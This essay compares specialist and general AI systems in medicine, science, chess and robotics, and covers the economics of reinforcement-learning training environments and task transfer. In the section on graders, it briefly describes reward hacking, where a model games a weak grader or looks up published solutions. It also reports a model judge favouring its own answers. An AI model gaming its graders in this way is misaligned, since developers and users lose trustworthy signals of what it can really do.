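OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It alleged, among other things, that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had earlier asked the company for access to its system for a rival product. Oermann stands by the results and says his team disclosed its relevant interests.

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 American physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general models with web search: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The physicians didn't know which systems they were comparing. They judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the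 rest. Feng and colleagues subtract losses from wins, which puts OpenEvidence about 30 points ahead of GPT-5.5. Averaged over all three rivals, OpenEvidence was 24.7 points ahead on accuracy and 38.8 points ahead on the quality of its sources. Claude and Gemini were close to zero on accuracy, and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1.

GPT-5.5 did poorly partly because its answers were short. Its answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's.

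The more serious problem is that OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians, although the researchers have no affiliation with the company. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians it contacted completed the survey. About half of the respondents had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among those who didn't. The Oermann study has a similar weakness, because its real questions came from an institution's own version of ChatGPT, as Feng and colleagues note. Each kind of system therefore won on questions that its own users had asked. Doctors may well take different questions to different tools. Adam Rodman, a physician who studies medical AI, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up something like a drug dose, and a general model for a second opinion on a difficult case.

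OpenEvidence still led by 14.1 points on accuracy when Feng and colleagues used questions from HealthBench, one of the public tests in the Oermann study. Physicians compared the answers in Feng and colleagues' study, whereas a panel of AI models graded the HealthBench answers in the Oermann study. When Feng and colleagues asked AI models to repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models usually agreed on the best system but ranked the others quite differently, and GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers.

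OpenEvidence's lead suggests that work on sources and presentation for one group of users can be very valuable. It doesn't support building a medical system from scratch, because OpenEvidence is also a language model. Nobody has yet shown that either kind of system makes patients healthier.

Older comparisons had the same weakness. *GastroGPT*'s developers reported that their model for specialists in digestive diseases received an average expert rating of 8.1 out of 10, against 5.2 for GPT-4, but on only ten simulated cases. By contrast, *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* recounts that Microsoft's Medprompt matched or beat medical fine-tuning by giving a general model well-chosen examples in the prompt and combining several of its answers. The general model was GPT-4, made by OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested heavily.

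### Proteins and weather

Protein structure prediction is the best case for specialists. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists want to predict the shape from the sequence. Goldfeder and colleagues call DeepMind's AlphaFold the archetype of a successful specialist. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 entered a competition whose organisers withhold newly measured structures until all predictions are in. Its median score was 92.4 out of 100, about as close to the measured shape as another laboratory measurement might be.

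AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures, which laboratories had been adding to a public database since the 1970s. Its design also suits the problem closely. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other useful, so the two positions tend to change together across species. AlphaFold therefore looks up related proteins and searches them for positions that change together.

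Meta later trained a network closer to a language model, which learned to fill in hidden amino acids in millions of sequences. Its system, ESMFold, used what the network had learned to predict structures without looking up related sequences. It was much faster than AlphaFold but less accurate on average. Nobody appears to have shown that a chatbot can match either system from the sequence alone. General models can call AlphaFold as a tool, but the specialist still makes the prediction.

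AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of AlphaFold, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It is more general than the separate programs that already existed for these tasks, and it was more accurate than many of them, though it is still specialised compared with a chatbot. The tasks all depend on the same chemistry, so data on one can help with another.

The same thing happened in weather forecasting. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of reconstructed global weather. In 2023 it beat the leading European forecasting model, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere, on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Two years later, Microsoft researchers published Aurora, a model trained on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned separately for air pollution, ocean waves, the paths of tropical storms and detailed weather. It did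 better than existing forecasting systems in all four. Records of air pollution are much scarcer than records of weather, so a model that has already learned how air moves has an advantage.

A general language model isn't a serious rival here, partly because a forecast contains so many numbers. GraphCast describes the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of 1,038,240 points on the globe, about 236 million in all. A language model that wrote 100 numbers a second would need 27 days to write one such description, and a ten-day forecast in GraphCast's six-hour steps needs 40 of them. GraphCast produces the whole forecast in under a minute. It also benefited from the physics models, which had filled the gaps between old measurements to create the complete record it trained on. Forecasters had in effect supplied an accurate simulator along with the data.

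### Chess

Chess engines have an even better simulator, because the rules of chess are the whole of the world they need to predict. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google website for AI competitions, held a chess tournament for general models, and OpenAI's o3 won. Carlsen, who commented on the final, guessed that o3 played at a rating of about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. His own rating is above 2,800, and the engine Stockfish is at roughly 3,600 on lists that rank engines against one another. These scales don't match exactly. If they did, the standard formula would give o3 an expected score of

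1 ÷ (1 + 10^((3,600 − 1,200)/400)) ≈ 0.000001

per game, or about one point in a million games. Newer general models may well play better, but they have a long way to go.

In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, only on chess. They took positions from ten million games and had Stockfish, a specialist chess engine, score the possible moves. The network had 270 million weights, far fewer than GPT-3, and didn't search ahead, yet it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. So focused training made the difference, rather than the type of network, and Stockfish supplied the scores it learned from. Stockfish remains stronger, largely because it examines millions of positions a second.

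### Robots

Robotics researchers have run some unusually fair tests of specialist and general systems. They can train the same network once on a single task and once on many, then run both versions on the same robot. They call the program that turns camera images and instructions into movements a policy.

In 2023 a group of 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. They trained one fairly small network on the pool and compared it with the methods that individual laboratories had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory had little data, the shared network succeeded about 50% more often on average. Where a laboratory had a lot of data, the shared network did worse than the same network trained on that laboratory's data alone, but a much larger network trained on the pool did better than both. Facebook's researchers had found much the same pattern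 with languages.

The Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison in 2025. Its researchers trained one network on almost 1,700 hours of robot data covering hundreds of tasks, and trained separate networks of the same design on single tasks. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots in random order, and the people running the trials didn't know which network was in control. Without further training, the broad network had no consistent advantage over the single-task ones. After fine-tuning on the task being tested, it was more successful than they were and was less affected by changes such as unfamiliar lighting or objects. It could also learn a new task with a fifth to a third of the data needed by a network trained from scratch.

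This nearly meets the conditions for a fair comparison, except that broad training requires extra computation. A system trained broadly and then specialized beats both the pure generalist and the pure specialist.

Unfamiliar places are a harder test. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never entered. Only about 2% of the examples in its first stage of training showed a mobile robot doing housework, and the rest came from other robots and the web. After training in about 100 homes, it did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. This matters more to a seller of household robots than a record score, because collecting training data in every customer's home would be impractical. Practice on particular jobs still helped after broad training. Later that year the company had a newer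 model practise jobs such as making espresso, and on some of the hardest jobs this more than doubled the amount of work it finished in an hour.

Specialists keep a clear lead where a robot must react very quickly. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich reported that Swift, a racing drone, had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They had trained its small network in a simulator corrected with measurements from real flights. Swift issued 100 commands a second, while the largest version of RT-2, Google's general robot policy of the same year, issued one to three. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 centimetres between commands at Swift's rate. At three commands a second it would travel more than nine metres and probably hit a gate.

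### Tasks for which nobody has built a specialist

General systems can be compared with specialists only on tasks for which somebody has built a specialist, and people build specialists for tasks that are valuable, common and easy to score. Protein structure prediction had decades of public data and a regular competition with hidden answers, and chess has exact rules. These comparisons therefore overrepresent the tasks that suit specialists best, so AlphaFold's success at predicting protein structures is little evidence that a specialist would be better for a biologist who wants to count macrophages.

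General models' success on some tasks doesn't easily carry over to others either. They are strongest in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, where people have written a lot down. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems reached gold-medal level on olympiad questions but still struggled with some seemingly simpler tasks, such as counting the objects in an image. Counting cells on a slide is the same kind of task.

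Better evidence comes from experiments in which task data are scarce. The robot policies are one example, since broad training helped most where a laboratory had few recordings of its own. Another is TabPFN, a model for making predictions from tables, which researchers in Freiburg, Germany, published in 2025. They trained it on millions of artificial tables. For a new problem, such as predicting which customers will pay late, it learns from past cases supplied as input, without retraining. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it took 2.8 seconds to beat a combination of the best conventional methods, which the researchers had spent four hours tuning for each table. TabPFN and the conventional methods had the same data about the task, so the result is good evidence for broad training on small problems. But tables are very regular, and the researchers designed the artificial ones to resemble real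 ones.

A specialist system may not be worth building even if it would outperform a general one. Suppose a general model classifies 85% of the biologist's dots correctly, and a classifier trained on 10,000 labelled dots would get 97% right. If the laboratory has only 500 dots to classify, nobody will label 10,000 to train the better system. The realistic alternative to the general model is for the biologist to classify the dots by hand, which would take an afternoon. Before using the model instead, the laboratory would want to know how often it is wrong. Labelling 100 dots and checking the model's answers against them would give a rough estimate, but for many small tasks even a check like this takes longer than doing the whole task by hand.

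## Are today's general models still trained task by task?

Google gave Gemini Deep Think extra mathematics training before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Developers now normally follow pretraining with training on specific kinds of work, such as programming, spreadsheets and customer support. Much of this training takes place in reinforcement learning (RL) environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model learns by trial and error. If a general model needs separate training for every kind of work, its developer faces much the same endless list of tasks as the people who wrote rules for expert systems.

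### One training step in a copied spreadsheet

Barber and Denain, writing about the market for these environments in a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, give a copy of Excel as an example. The environment consists of the spreadsheet program, its files and the actions open to the model, such as clicking a cell or typing a formula. Each task adds a prompt and a grader. A prompt might ask the model to turn a sheet of raw data into a pivot table (a kind of summary table) that shows revenue by region. The grader then compares the model's table with a reference solution. One copy of the program can support hundreds of tasks.

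Suppose the model attempts the pivot table eight times. It chooses its actions partly at random, so the attempts differ. Two produce the right table and score 1, and the other six score 0, so the average is 0.25. A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation subtracts this average from each score, giving the good attempts 0.75 and the bad ones −0.25. The training software then changes the weights to make the actions in the good attempts slightly more likely and those in the bad attempts slightly less likely. The scores don't show which action caused the result. If a good attempt included a pointless click, this step makes the click more likely too, and such accidents cancel out only over many more attempts.

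If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted tasks on which the model already succeeds at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 3%, a group of eight attempts has only a 22% chance of including a success, while a group of 64 has an 86% chance, so training on hard tasks takes a lot of computing. Tasks also become less useful as the model improves, and one suggestion was to drop a task once the model gets it right about 70% of the time.

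Pandya, Gupta and colleagues at Microsoft published the settings of a small training run of this type in *Echoverse*. They used copies of five applications, including an online bank and a site for holiday lettings. They first let the model try each task four times and kept only the 353 tasks it solved once, twice or three times. Each training step used 128 attempts, eight at each of 16 tasks. The grader checked the application's database, so the model couldn't get credit for just claiming to have made a booking. A second model gave extra credit for individual actions that had a useful effect. After 50 steps, or about 6,400 attempts, the average score on 125 unseen tasks rose from 58.8% to 68.0%. These tasks came from the same five applications, so the result is an example of what Chollet calls local generalisation.

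### What developers buy

By early 2026 Barber and Denain had gathered answers from 18 people at AI companies and at start-ups that build environments. Mathematics and programming came first because a computer can easily check the answers. Demand for mathematics may now be shrinking, and one founder said that practising it transfers less well to other skills. Programming remains a major market. Office work with business software is growing quickly, with tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides from a brief.

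Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a few complicated programming tasks cost $20,000. The software copies cost extra, about $20,000 for a simple website and around $300,000 for a faithful replica of a product like Slack. A developer that wants to stop its competitors from buying the same material pays four or five times as much.

Much of the money pays for expert labour. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes what a developer might order to make a model better at PowerPoint. The supplier copies the program, then hires management consultants and professional designers to write a scoring guide for slide decks, because no simple check can distinguish a good deck from a bad one.

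Graders can also be too easy to cheat. A grader for the pivot table that checks only the totals would reward a model for typing them in by hand, and the model might never learn to make the table. This is called reward hacking, and Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said protection against it was the most important sign of quality. In programming tasks, a model can search for a published solution or look at later versions of the code in the project's history. Suppliers need many rounds of checking to fix such flaws. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was much harder. Another interviewee worried that contractors have language models write the tasks.

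Broken software can also deny a model credit for doing the right thing. In Pandya and colleagues' copy of a rental site, a faulty control for the number of guests made many bookings impossible. After they repaired it, the share of affected bookings that could be completed rose from 48% to 78%. A model trained on the repaired site scored 38.5%, compared with 16.2% for one trained on the earlier version, although the researchers had also made other changes and tested each model on its own version of the site.

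Nobody appears to have published a newer survey of prices per task, but the business has grown. An executive at the data supplier Scale AI says that more than half of the company's training work involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Its competitor Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that builds environments, in July 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). That month, Mercor's chief executive said its annual revenue rate had reached $2 billion, double the rate four months before. Mercor pays 60% to 70% of what it bills to its contractors, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. ChinaTalk estimates that American suppliers sell Chinese AI companies about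 half a billion dollars' worth of data. All of these totals include other kinds of expert data as well as environments.

*The data industry is still immature*, a set of second-hand notes from 2026, mentions prices of over $1 million for a single environment. That is far more than the $300,000 price of the Slack copy, but the figures may be compatible if the larger one includes the tasks, since 500 tasks at $2,000 each would cost $1 million.

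### How far a billion dollars goes

In September 2025 the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Anthropic has not confirmed the report. How many tasks that money could buy depends mainly on the price per task.

| | At $200 per task | At $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks for $1 billion | 5 million | 500,000 |
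| Tasks for each O\*NET task statement | 265 | 27 |
| Computing, at $2,400 per task | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |

Including the cost of the software copies reduces these numbers. If a $20,000 copy of a website supports 200 tasks at $200 each, the total cost is $300 per task, and $1 billion buys about 3.3 million tasks. If a $300,000 copy of Slack supports 200 tasks at $2,000 each, the total is $3,500 per task, and $1 billion buys about 286,000.

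The computing estimate comes from Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) expected a typical attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. At $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time, one attempt costs $7.50. A group of 64 attempts costs $480, and if the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. They conclude that paying only $100 for a task makes little sense, because a bad task wastes far more than that in computing.

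Mechanize benefits if developers believe this estimate, which is probably too high for an average task. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) pointed out in the comments under his post *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that public prices can easily be three times what AI companies pay for the computing, and that many tasks are much shorter. Dividing by three alone lowers the estimate to $800 per task. Even then, training on 5 million tasks would require $4 billion of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for all of OpenAI's research computing in 2026, and Anthropic is a smaller company. A developer with $1 billion to spend would therefore probably buy fewer and better tasks than the left-hand column suggests.

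At either price, there are few enough occupations that a large AI company could afford to give its model some practice at all 923 that O\*NET covers in detail. Buying 1,000 practice tasks for each occupation would take 923,000 tasks and cost between $185 million and $1.85 billion.

A developer could not afford to do the same for every workplace. The United States has about six million firms with employees. Suppose each does just ten tasks in its own way, as the biologist's laboratory does when preparing slides. Buying one practice task for each would take 60 million practice tasks and cost between $12 billion and $120 billion, not counting computing. Suppliers would first have to find out what the firms' tasks were, and many would be out of date by the time training finished. The developer therefore has to hope that practice at a standard version of a job carries over to the local versions.

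Training tasks may get cheaper if AI systems take over building them. Pandya and colleagues had AI agents write the applications, create and test the tasks, and fix faults, with people supervising. Greenblatt had thought in September 2025 that AI systems would struggle to build high-quality environments mostly on their own. Cheaper tasks would help a developer cover more standard jobs, but an agent can't create tasks that teach a laboratory's habits if nobody has told it about them.

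### What the spending implies

Patel argues in his December 2025 essay that all this practice is evidence against human-like AI arriving within a few years. Either models will soon be able to learn on the job, in which case building these skills in beforehand is pointless, or they won't, in which case AGI is not close. People don't rehearse every program they might someday need. He sees the same weakness in robotics. A person can learn to control an existing robot remotely and do useful work with very little training, so the robot's body is evidently good enough. Yet developers still collect recordings from many homes to teach models to fold laundry.

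Some people who expect rapid progress reply that practice on specific tasks is only a means of building an automated AI researcher, which will then discover a better way to learn. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. He also points out that an AI researcher doesn't need a consultant's skill with slides, so developers would have little reason to pay for PowerPoint practice if they expected this route to work soon.

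Patel draws on the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the practice to the expert systems of the 1980s. Millidge's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* attributes much of the recent improvement in test scores to billions of dollars spent paying doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and examples of reasoning aimed at the abilities being tested. The experts' knowledge now goes into examples that a model learns to imitate, rather than into rules as it did in the 1980s. The need for so much careful preparation made Millidge expect AGI slightly later than before.

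His comparison fits the labour involved, since today's suppliers depend on expert time and repeated checks, as McDermott did. But a scoring guide requires less from an expert than a rule does. A designer grading slides only has to recognise a good deck, while an XCON engineer had to state how to produce a good result. A rule about panel space also affected only one kind of work, whereas training on one spreadsheet changes weights that the model uses for everything. Only experiments can show whether that change helps with other tasks.

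A developer whose model is excellent at learning on the job might still pay to train it beforehand, because it can train one model on a skill and then copy it. Suppose a model could learn a popular accounting program on the job at a cost of $20 per customer in mistakes and extra computing. With a million customers, that comes to $20 million. Training it beforehand on 1,000 tasks, at $2,000 per task plus $2,400 per task for computing, would cost $4.4 million. If only one customer needs the skill, as with one laboratory's slides, learning on the job would cost $20, while training beforehand would still cost $4.4 million.

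Patel accepts this reasoning for common tools, but he thinks people underestimate how much of a job consists of skills that only one company needs. The accounting example supports him, but it also shows that he is too strict in allowing only two possibilities, since advance training can be worthwhile even for a system that learns well. Competition is another reason to spend on it, because a company that expects much better learners in three years still wants the best spreadsheet model this year. Still, the spending suggests that developers don't think pretraining alone produces enough skill at the jobs they want to sell models for.

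### Could enough practice produce generality?

Mechanize's founders offer a different reply, based on the shift from fine-tuning a model for each task to prompting GPT-3. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) thought that reinforcement learning had not yet made a similar shift. They agreed with critics that models trained in a few environments do badly outside them, but predicted that training across thousands of varied environments would produce a model that adapts quickly to entirely new tasks.

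They estimated how much practice this might take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from China, trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person 50,000 hours, or nearly six years without a break. For reinforcement learning to use as much computing as the largest models used for pretraining, they thought a developer would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years.

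Ten thousand years of practice is 87.6 million hours. If each task takes seven hours, the average in GDPval, the developer needs about 12.5 million tasks. Buying them from experts would cost $2.5 billion to $25 billion at the prices Barber and Denain found. Barnett and colleagues therefore proposed that models practise by rebuilding existing software. The model receives a detailed specification, and the grader checks whether its program behaves exactly like the original. So much software exists that people wouldn't have to invent each task. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that good tests are still hard to write, that exact copying is an unusual kind of programming, and that a model trained this way may be no good at management.

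In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) distinguish adding tasks from adding environments. A thousand new pivot-table tasks give a model more goals in the same spreadsheet program, where every button still does the same thing. A different program changes which actions are possible and what they do. They expect only new environments to teach a model to work out unfamiliar rules, but they argue for this without reporting a new experiment.

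### Tests of transfer

The most encouraging result comes from Surge AI, another company that sells environments. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) simulates a retailer of computer parts, with more than 2,500 records of customers, orders, products and policies, and 23 tools for looking up and changing records. The model works in customer support. One task is to check whether the parts in an order fit together, recommend a replacement if they don't, and calculate the new price.

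The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese open-weight model, on 1,000 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. A language model graded the answers against criteria that experts had written, and the reward was the share of criteria met. In the final test, an answer counted as correct only if it met all of them. They also used several outside tests.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
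| 150 unseen tasks at the same retailer | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| Single calls to software tools (BFCL Simple) | 91.5% | 93.5% |
| Several tool calls at once (BFCL Parallel) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| Customer service for another retailer (τ²-Bench) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Long jobs across 32 applications (Toolathlon) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

At the imaginary retailer, training on 1,000 tasks was enough for the model to overtake Claude Opus 4.5 and almost match GPT-5.1, two general models that started out much stronger. Toolathlon is more relevant to transfer because its 108 tasks include managing servers and marking coursework. After training, the model solved about seven more of these tasks per run, and the number it solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19.

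After training, the model also averaged 33.2 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 27.9. It may have learned to keep checking its work, which helps with servers as well as customer support. Learning a general habit like this is real transfer, but a developer can teach it only once, so 1,000 tasks from another imaginary company might add much less. Surge AI credits the gains to the realism and variety of its environment. It didn't train the same model in a cheaper or simpler one, so the experiment can't show whether those qualities were responsible.

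Pandya and colleagues did make such a comparison, though with a different kind of training. They trained models to imitate successful attempts in copies of a recipe site and of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, then tested them on the real sites. One set of copies was shallow, with short, separate tasks, and the other was deep, so that early actions affected what was possible later. On the recipe site, success fell from 80% to 75% after shallow training and rose to 85% after deep training. On Hugging Face, it stayed at 48% after shallow training and rose to 65% after deep training. Each site had only a few dozen tasks, so the five-point drop is just a couple of tasks, and it is uncertain whether shallow training does harm. The gain from deep training on Hugging Face is larger, at about six tasks out of 37.

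In their main experiment, the gains were much smaller outside the training environments. They trained a model with 9 billion weights to imitate about 21,000 successful attempts by GPT-5.4 in twelve environments. Its average score in tests based on those environments rose about 31 points, from 36.5% to 67.1%. On two tests that use live websites, the gains were between 3 and 8 points. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests, because the live tests mostly involve finding information on public pages, while the training mostly involved changing records behind a login.

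The same experiment supports Zhang and colleagues' distinction. When the researchers increased the number of attempts from 6,400 to about 20,000 in the same environments, the score on one live test rose only from 54.8% to 55.6%, and the score on the other fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding environments kept improving the first score. Training on one kind of task also sometimes helped with another. A model trained only on calendar controls improved from 62.8% to 82.1% on unfamiliar search filters, nearly as much as one trained on filters. Both had started with very little training in using a browser, so they may have learned mostly the basics that the two controls share.

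Research on reasoning problems also finds that transfer depends on the subject. In 2025 Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on six kinds of problem. The models got better at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text, even when they practiced on other subjects. They improved much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they practiced on those problems. This suggests that reinforcement learning partly brings out abilities the models already gained in pretraining, and that it transfers least to subjects with the least pretraining text. A task peculiar to one workplace is an extreme case, since hardly anyone has written about it.

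The training method also affects whether learning one task improves a model's performance on others. Maggie Huan and colleagues examined more than 20 models tuned for reasoning and found that most of those that became good at mathematics improved little in other areas. They then trained one model on mathematics in two ways. Reinforcement learning usually preserved or improved the model's other abilities, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged them.

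Together, these experiments rule out the idea that practice improves only the task practised. They don't show the rapid adaptation that Barnett and colleagues predicted, partly because they are so small. If each Corecraft task takes a person an hour, all 1,000 would take about six weeks of nonstop work, compared with the 10,000 years in the prediction. The experiments also measure how well a model does at new tasks, while the prediction is about how quickly it learns them. A better test would give models trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments the same unfamiliar program and count how many examples each needs to learn to use it.

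Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which sells the training, is cautious too. He told Kantrowitz that there is proof of some generalisation but that it has "fundamental limitations". He also sees models from different companies becoming less alike, as some focus on programming and others on business or consumer use.

### Learning during use

Learning on the job, which researchers call continual learning, would make much of this practice unnecessary for local tasks. Patel expects it to improve gradually, as in-context learning has since GPT-3. He predicted that some company would release a first version in 2026, and that models would take another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do.

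The simplest approach doesn't change the model's weights. A program built around the model saves notes about past work in a file and adds them to later prompts. This works well for rules that people can write down, such as which manager approves invoices above $5,000. It's less useful for identifying the macrophages, because the biologist may recognise them without being able to say how. The program also has to find the right note among thousands, and the model has to apply it correctly.

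Changing the weights avoids these problems but can damage what the model already knows. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a language model to write its own study notes on a passage and then fine-tune itself on them. It then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, compared with 33.5% after training on the original text alone. As it studied more passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones.

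In early 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this forgetting. They put an expert's example in a model's prompt, let the model produce its own answer, and then trained it to answer the same way without the example. The model learned new skills better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and it could learn several in a row without losing the earlier ones. But this was a controlled experiment with a few skills, far fewer than the hundred small tasks a day that Patel has in mind.

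Companies can also train models on feedback from many users. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in September 2025 that several times a day it retrained the model that suggests edits, using programmers' decisions to accept or reject suggestions as the reward. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. The method works because programmers make millions of these decisions, each taking a second. The model learns what programmers in general like. A single laboratory produces far too little feedback to use the same method.

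Millidge suggested to Patel that specialised agents could do different jobs, then pass on what they learn to a central model. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the second thousand AI consultants would learn much less that is new than the first thousand. That is likely for the common parts of consulting, but less likely for facts about clients, because each new client has its own. Brendan Foody, Mercor's co-chief executive, expects the demand for local training to last. In CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026), he says that every company will need a way to train and test AI agents "on its own work", which is what Mercor hopes to sell.

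The developer of a central model would have to record where each lesson applies. If the developer combines what agents learn about dates at British and American firms without recording where each lesson came from, the shared model gets worse at handling dates for both. Many clients will also refuse to let their supplier use what an agent has learned in their offices to improve a competitor's agent.

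## Could many narrow systems cover the same ground?

A company can also meet its local needs with a separate narrow system for each task. Whether this costs more than adapting one general system depends on the number of tasks, the price of each narrow system and how often people use it.

### When one general system is cheaper

Suppose a general system costs *G* to develop and a further *a* for each task that someone adapts it to, while a specialist costs *b* per task. For *n* tasks, the general system costs *G* + *an* and the specialists cost *bn*. The general system is therefore cheaper when

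*n* > *G* ÷ (*b* − *a*)

The prices here are illustrative. Suppose *G* is $1 billion and *a* is $1,000, enough to write instructions and check a sample of answers. If a specialist costs $100,000, the general system is cheaper beyond about 10,100 tasks. If a specialist costs $5,000, the threshold rises to 250,000 tasks. If a specialist costs no more than adapting the general system, the general system is never cheaper, however many tasks there are.

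Here *n* counts tasks across all customers. A single firm never pays *G* directly, because the developer recovers it through the price of each use, so a firm with one task compares only set-up and running costs. Suppose a specialist system costs $100,000 to set up, $99,000 more than the general system, and saves one cent per use. It repays the difference after 9.9 million uses, which a payments company checking 50,000 invoices a day would reach in 198 days. The biologist with 500 dots to classify would save five dollars in running costs.

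The cheapest arrangement is therefore often a mix of specialized systems and a general one. Suppose there are a million tasks, each used in proportion to 1/rank, and the most common task comes up ten billion times during a system's life. About 1,010 tasks then have enough uses to justify building a specialized system. Those systems would handle slightly more than half of all uses, leaving the general system with the rest, spread across 99.9% of the tasks.

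The cost model treats the price of a specialist as independent of *G*, which is often wrong. A firm can cheaply fine-tune a pretrained model on its invoices because somebody else paid for the pretraining. If the specialists all start from a model that costs as much as the general system, their total cost is *G* + *bn*, and they are the better choice only if they cost less to run or do better work. Starting from a smaller model would make them more competitive.

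### What a specialist cost in practice

In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) estimated the cost of computer vision, software that interprets images. They went through O\*NET by hand and found 420 visual tasks, such as checking that a tray contains the required items. They asked people who knew each job how accurate the work has to be, and used the answers to estimate how many labelled images a pretrained vision model would need to match a worker. They added the costs of computing, engineering and yearly retraining, and compared the five-year total with what firms pay people for the same work.

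Svanberg and colleagues give the example of a bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients. A camera system that spotted spoiled ingredients would save roughly $14,000 a year. Their engineering costs, taken from an earlier case study, are $1,765,000 to build a system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. At their 5% discount rate, that comes to about $2.9 million over five years, excluding data and computing. Counting only the wages saved, the bakery would need about 220 bakers to break even.

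Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of the pay for visual tasks was for work worth automating at the prices of the time. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. The share rose from 23% to 49% in a bare-bones case that assumed free data, free computing and a small engineering team.

Sharing made a much bigger difference. If one system did each task for the entire economy, 88% of the pay would be worth replacing. An ingredient checker that every bakery used would still be a narrow system, so the study is much stronger evidence against narrow systems that one firm builds for itself than against narrow systems in general. But someone would have to persuade thousands of bakeries to buy the checker and share their pictures of bad flour. A shared system may also fail on a related task.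 Software that finds broken bones in X-rays, for example, may not find cancer in ultrasound scans. *The last mile problem in AI*, which members of the team wrote for Brookings, predicts a burst of automation where it already saves money, followed by a slower phase that depends on lower costs or new business models.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, drops the assumption that a system must replace a worker completely at a task. Firms can instead buy a less accurate system and keep people for the cases it leaves uncertain. The group fine-tuned a vision model under 80 combinations of data, model size and number of categories. On a yes-or-no task, their formula implies that a small training budget would save about 80% of the work time and a larger one 91%. With 500 categories, as when a zoologist identifies species,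 the same budgets would save 35% and 75%. Because the last few points of accuracy are so expensive, firms often do best with a less accurate system.

Li and colleagues found that 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks was worth automating when each firm had its own system, though most of that work would be only partly automated. The share rose to 96.7% if all firms in an industry group used the same system. The 10.8% can't be compared directly with the earlier 23% because the two studies estimate the cost of accuracy differently, but both found that sharing systems matters most.

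### How general models change the calculation

Both studies assume that a pretrained vision model exists and that each task still needs its own fine-tuning. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledged that a model good enough to use without fine-tuning would change their results. They thought such a model was unlikely for most visual tasks, partly because companies keep their images private. One manufacturer they studied wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones, and no developer of a general model would have pictures of every firm's parts. They also expected progress to slow as training costs rose.

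General models that accept images are now widely available. The manufacturer can put pictures from its catalogue in a prompt, giving the model private information without fine-tuning. If that works well enough, a few days of testing replace a project that cost $1,765,000, so the 23% figure is best treated as historical.

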